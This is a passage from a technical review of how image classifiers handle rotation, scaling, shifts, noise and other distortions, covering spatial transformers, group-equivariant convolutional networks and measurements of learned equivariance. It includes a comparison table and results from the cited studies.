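Retraining evidence is thinner for the other families. The most relevant recent experiment concerns spatial transformers, which are small networks that estimate how a picture has been turned, resized or sheared and then undo the change before classification. A simple version predicts all six numbers of an affine map at once, and training often goes wrong because the predicted map can squash the picture into a line. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, split the map into separate steps instead:

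affine map = translation × reflection × rotation × shear × scaling.

Their network predicts each step within fixed limits, so it can't destroy the picture.

In one test, the classifier's weights stayed fixed and only the part that straightens the picture was trained. The classifier scored 98.9 per cent on upright handwritten digits and 53.0 per cent on rotated ones. With straightening, it scored 96.1 per cent on the rotated digits and lost about 2 points on the upright ones. Since the classifier had not changed, nearly all of the 46-point loss came from orientation. If an upside-down 6 looked exactly like a 9, accuracy on rotated digits could not exceed 90 per cent. The 96.1 per cent score is above that limit, so handwriting must usually contain other clues that distinguish the two.

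Schmidt and colleagues also tested larger changes on two collections of moth photographs, rotating the images by any angle, resizing them by up to a quarter and shearing them. On European moths, an ordinary classifier scored 90.2 per cent, one trained on augmented images 95.1, and the best spatial transformer 96.5. On moths from Ecuador, the scores were 61.7, 70.7 and 72.8. Augmentation alone therefore gives most of the improvement. Each collection has fewer than 1,700 photographs, and the changes include no shifts, so these results are only modest evidence about general affine maps.

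Straightening images can also lower accuracy. On a set of breast ultrasound images, spatial transformers reduced it from 92.3 per cent to about 85 per cent or less. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the training set had only 546 images, and partly because an ultrasound image's orientation carries information, since one side always faces the signal source.

### The checks applied to each family

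Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees for a fifth of a second each, and people were clearly more accurate than ResNet-152 and two older networks. Biscione and Bowers cite several experiments on shifts in which people who had learned a new object in one part of their visual field immediately recognised it in another.

The table applies all three checks. Cosine-wave distortions have two rows because a warp and a change of brightness raise different problems. "Weak" marks evidence that is indirect, comes from a small test or doesn't exist.

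| Family | Reversible? | Can people still do it? | Does retraining restore accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | No, the random values are unknown and clipping removes more | Yes, at moderate strength | Mostly: 29 to 67% on ImageNet-C |
| Rotation | Exactly for quarter turns of a square; other angles lose corners and fine detail | Yes, for quarter turns | Mostly: 75 to 91% on CIFAR-10, 68 to 74% on ImageNet |
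| Scaling | No, shrinking removes detail and enlarging removes the edges | Weak: no graded test | Partly: 65 to 73% at 128 pixels; weak for enlarging |
| Translation | Yes for whole pixels, except for what leaves the frame | Yes | Yes for shifts up to 10%; weak for large ones |
| General affine map | Nearly, if the picture stays in the frame | Weak: no graded test | Weak: 90 to 95% on European moths, without shifts |
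| DCT warp | Nearly, until the picture folds | Weak: no graded test | Weak: certified networks only, with no ordinary network for comparison |
| Pixel-value DCT perturbation | Yes for adding a known wave, except for clipping; no for deleting waves | Weak: pictures look recognisable, but nobody measured it | Weak: noise training helps at high frequencies and hurts at the lowest |

Rotation is the clearest case of a missing invariance because it passes every check, at least for quarter turns. Moderate noise is nearly as clear a case. It is irreversible, but people and retrained networks can both still classify the noisy images correctly. Scaling is a mixed case because shrinking an image also removes detail that retraining can't restore.

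It is reasonable to infer that classifiers lack invariance to general affine maps by default, since every such map includes a rotation or a stretch unless it only shifts or resizes the image. It is still a guess that they also lack invariance to DCT warps. A mild warp should not change the correct label, but no one has compared an ordinary network with a retrained one on the same warps.

### Building the invariance into the network

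Retraining teaches a network to give similar answers at different angles but doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, showed how to build the guarantee into the design. Their layer applies each filter in four orientations and keeps the results separate:

(w ∗ I)(p, r) = Σ w(R⁻ʳu) I(p + u), for r = 0, 1, 2, 3,

where R is a quarter turn and the sum runs over the cells u of the turned filter.

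The 3 by 3 edge detector from before has −1 in its left column and 1 in its right. On a vertical edge between black and white, its four orientations give 3, 0, −3 and 0. Rotating the picture by a quarter turn changes these to 0, 3, 0 and −3, which are the same numbers shifted one place, so the layer is equivariant. The largest number is 3 in both cases, so a later step that keeps only the maximum is invariant.

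Later layers have to treat the orientation r as they treat position, so that whole arrangements of parts turn together. *Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (Esteves, 2020) reviews Risi Kondor and Shubhendu Trivedi's theorem that a network is equivariant to a group of transformations if and only if its layers have this convolutional structure for that group.

The guarantee covers only the transformations in the design, so a network built for four orientations has no guarantee for a turn of 30 degrees. *HexaConv* (2018) uses a hexagonal grid of pixels, which maps onto itself under turns of 60 degrees instead of 90. The classification in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) includes other designs that cover continuous rotation, reflection and changes of size. In practice, borders and subsampling weaken all of these guarantees, as they do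 for shifts. The method can't cover Gaussian noise, because every transformation in a group must have an inverse and noise has none.

Esteves reports that equivariant networks need fewer training examples and fewer parameters, particularly when objects appear at arbitrary angles. The benefit is less clear for ordinary photographs, because a bias toward upright objects helps a classifier when nearly every picture is upright, and processing the extra orientations takes more computation.

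### How much invariance do ordinary networks learn?

Accuracy is an indirect measure of invariance, so some researchers measure the network's response itself. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), by Nate Gruver and colleagues, uses the rate at which a network's output departs from equivariance when a transformation begins. For rotation, it turns the input by a small angle θ, turns the output back, and takes the derivative at θ = 0:

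D(I) = d/dθ [T′₋θ f(Tθ I)] at θ = 0.

The local equivariance error is the average squared length of D, divided by the number of outputs. Class scores have no orientation to turn back, so for them D is the rate at which the scores change as the picture starts to turn. The chain rule also makes it possible to calculate how much each layer contributes.

Across hundreds of trained models, Gruver and colleagues found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant whatever their design, and that trained transformers could surpass convolutional networks. They traced many of the violations of equivariance to aliasing. Their measure describes only the start of a severity curve, and a network that responds smoothly to a 0.1-degree rotation can still fail at 45 degrees.

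*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023), by Robert-Jan Bruintjes and colleagues, found that augmentation, convolution and a smaller network all increased learned equivariance. On ImageNet, networks that were more equivariant to shifts also tended to be more accurate.

*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* concludes that a network's invariances come mainly from the variation already in its training images, and that augmentation adds to those invariances. This would explain why convolutional networks and transformers respond similarly to large shifts despite their different designs.

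Further training can undo a learned invariance. Biscione and Bowers trained networks on pictures of objects placed all over a black canvas until they reached at least 95 per cent accuracy. They then trained the networks on the same objects in a single position. When the objects appeared all over the canvas again, accuracy had fallen to 79.6 per cent. A general classifier adapted to centred product photographs could lose its tolerance of shifts in the same way.

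### How well does the usual recipe predict the losses?

ImageNet classifiers are usually trained with random resized crops and left-right flips, which suggests that they should lose little accuracy to distortions these cover and much more to others. Several of ResNet-50's results fit this pattern. Left-right flips, 5 per cent shifts and enlarging 1.5 times each lower its accuracy by less than 5 points, while up-down flips and 45-degree turns each lower it by 15 or more.

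Engstrom and colleagues tested part of the rule by training networks without random crops. On ImageNet, the accuracy lost to random shifts rose from 2.7 to 4.1 points, while the loss from random rotations stayed between 8.0 and 8.1. This fits the rule's prediction that crops help with shifts but not rotations. On CIFAR-10, the loss from shifts rose from 4.1 to 8.4 points, but the loss from rotations also rose, from 17.3 to 21.1.

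The ImageNet result also limits the rule, because even without crops in training, random shifts lower accuracy by only 4 points. Much of the tolerance must therefore come from convolution and the variety of positions in photographs. Crops matter more for the worst shift, where removing them increases the accuracy loss from 15.5 to 25.6 points.

Small rotations are a similar exception to the rule. The training recipe contains no rotation, yet a 10-degree turn lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.6 points, probably because photographs already vary in tilt. Shrinking is an exception in the opposite direction. The recipe resizes every picture, but its crops mostly enlarge objects, so halving the size still lowers accuracy by 16.6 points. The range of sizes in training therefore predicts the loss better than whether training includes resizing at all.

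The training recipe barely predicts how much noise will hurt a particular model. In Kim and colleagues' test, vision transformers with the same recipe lost 9 to 35 points under the same noise, depending on their size. The amount of training data may also matter. The 2023 review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* reports that design and training method made little systematic difference to robustness, but that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to people across 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures. Two models surpassed people on the combined score.

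Zimmerli and colleagues estimated both effects across their 36 models. Ten times as much training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the share of correct answers lost to distortion, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. Models trained on more data also tend to be larger (correlation 0.59), so these simple fits don't fully separate the two effects. Rotation was not among the distortions tested, so we can't tell from these fits whether larger models or more data reduce upright bias.
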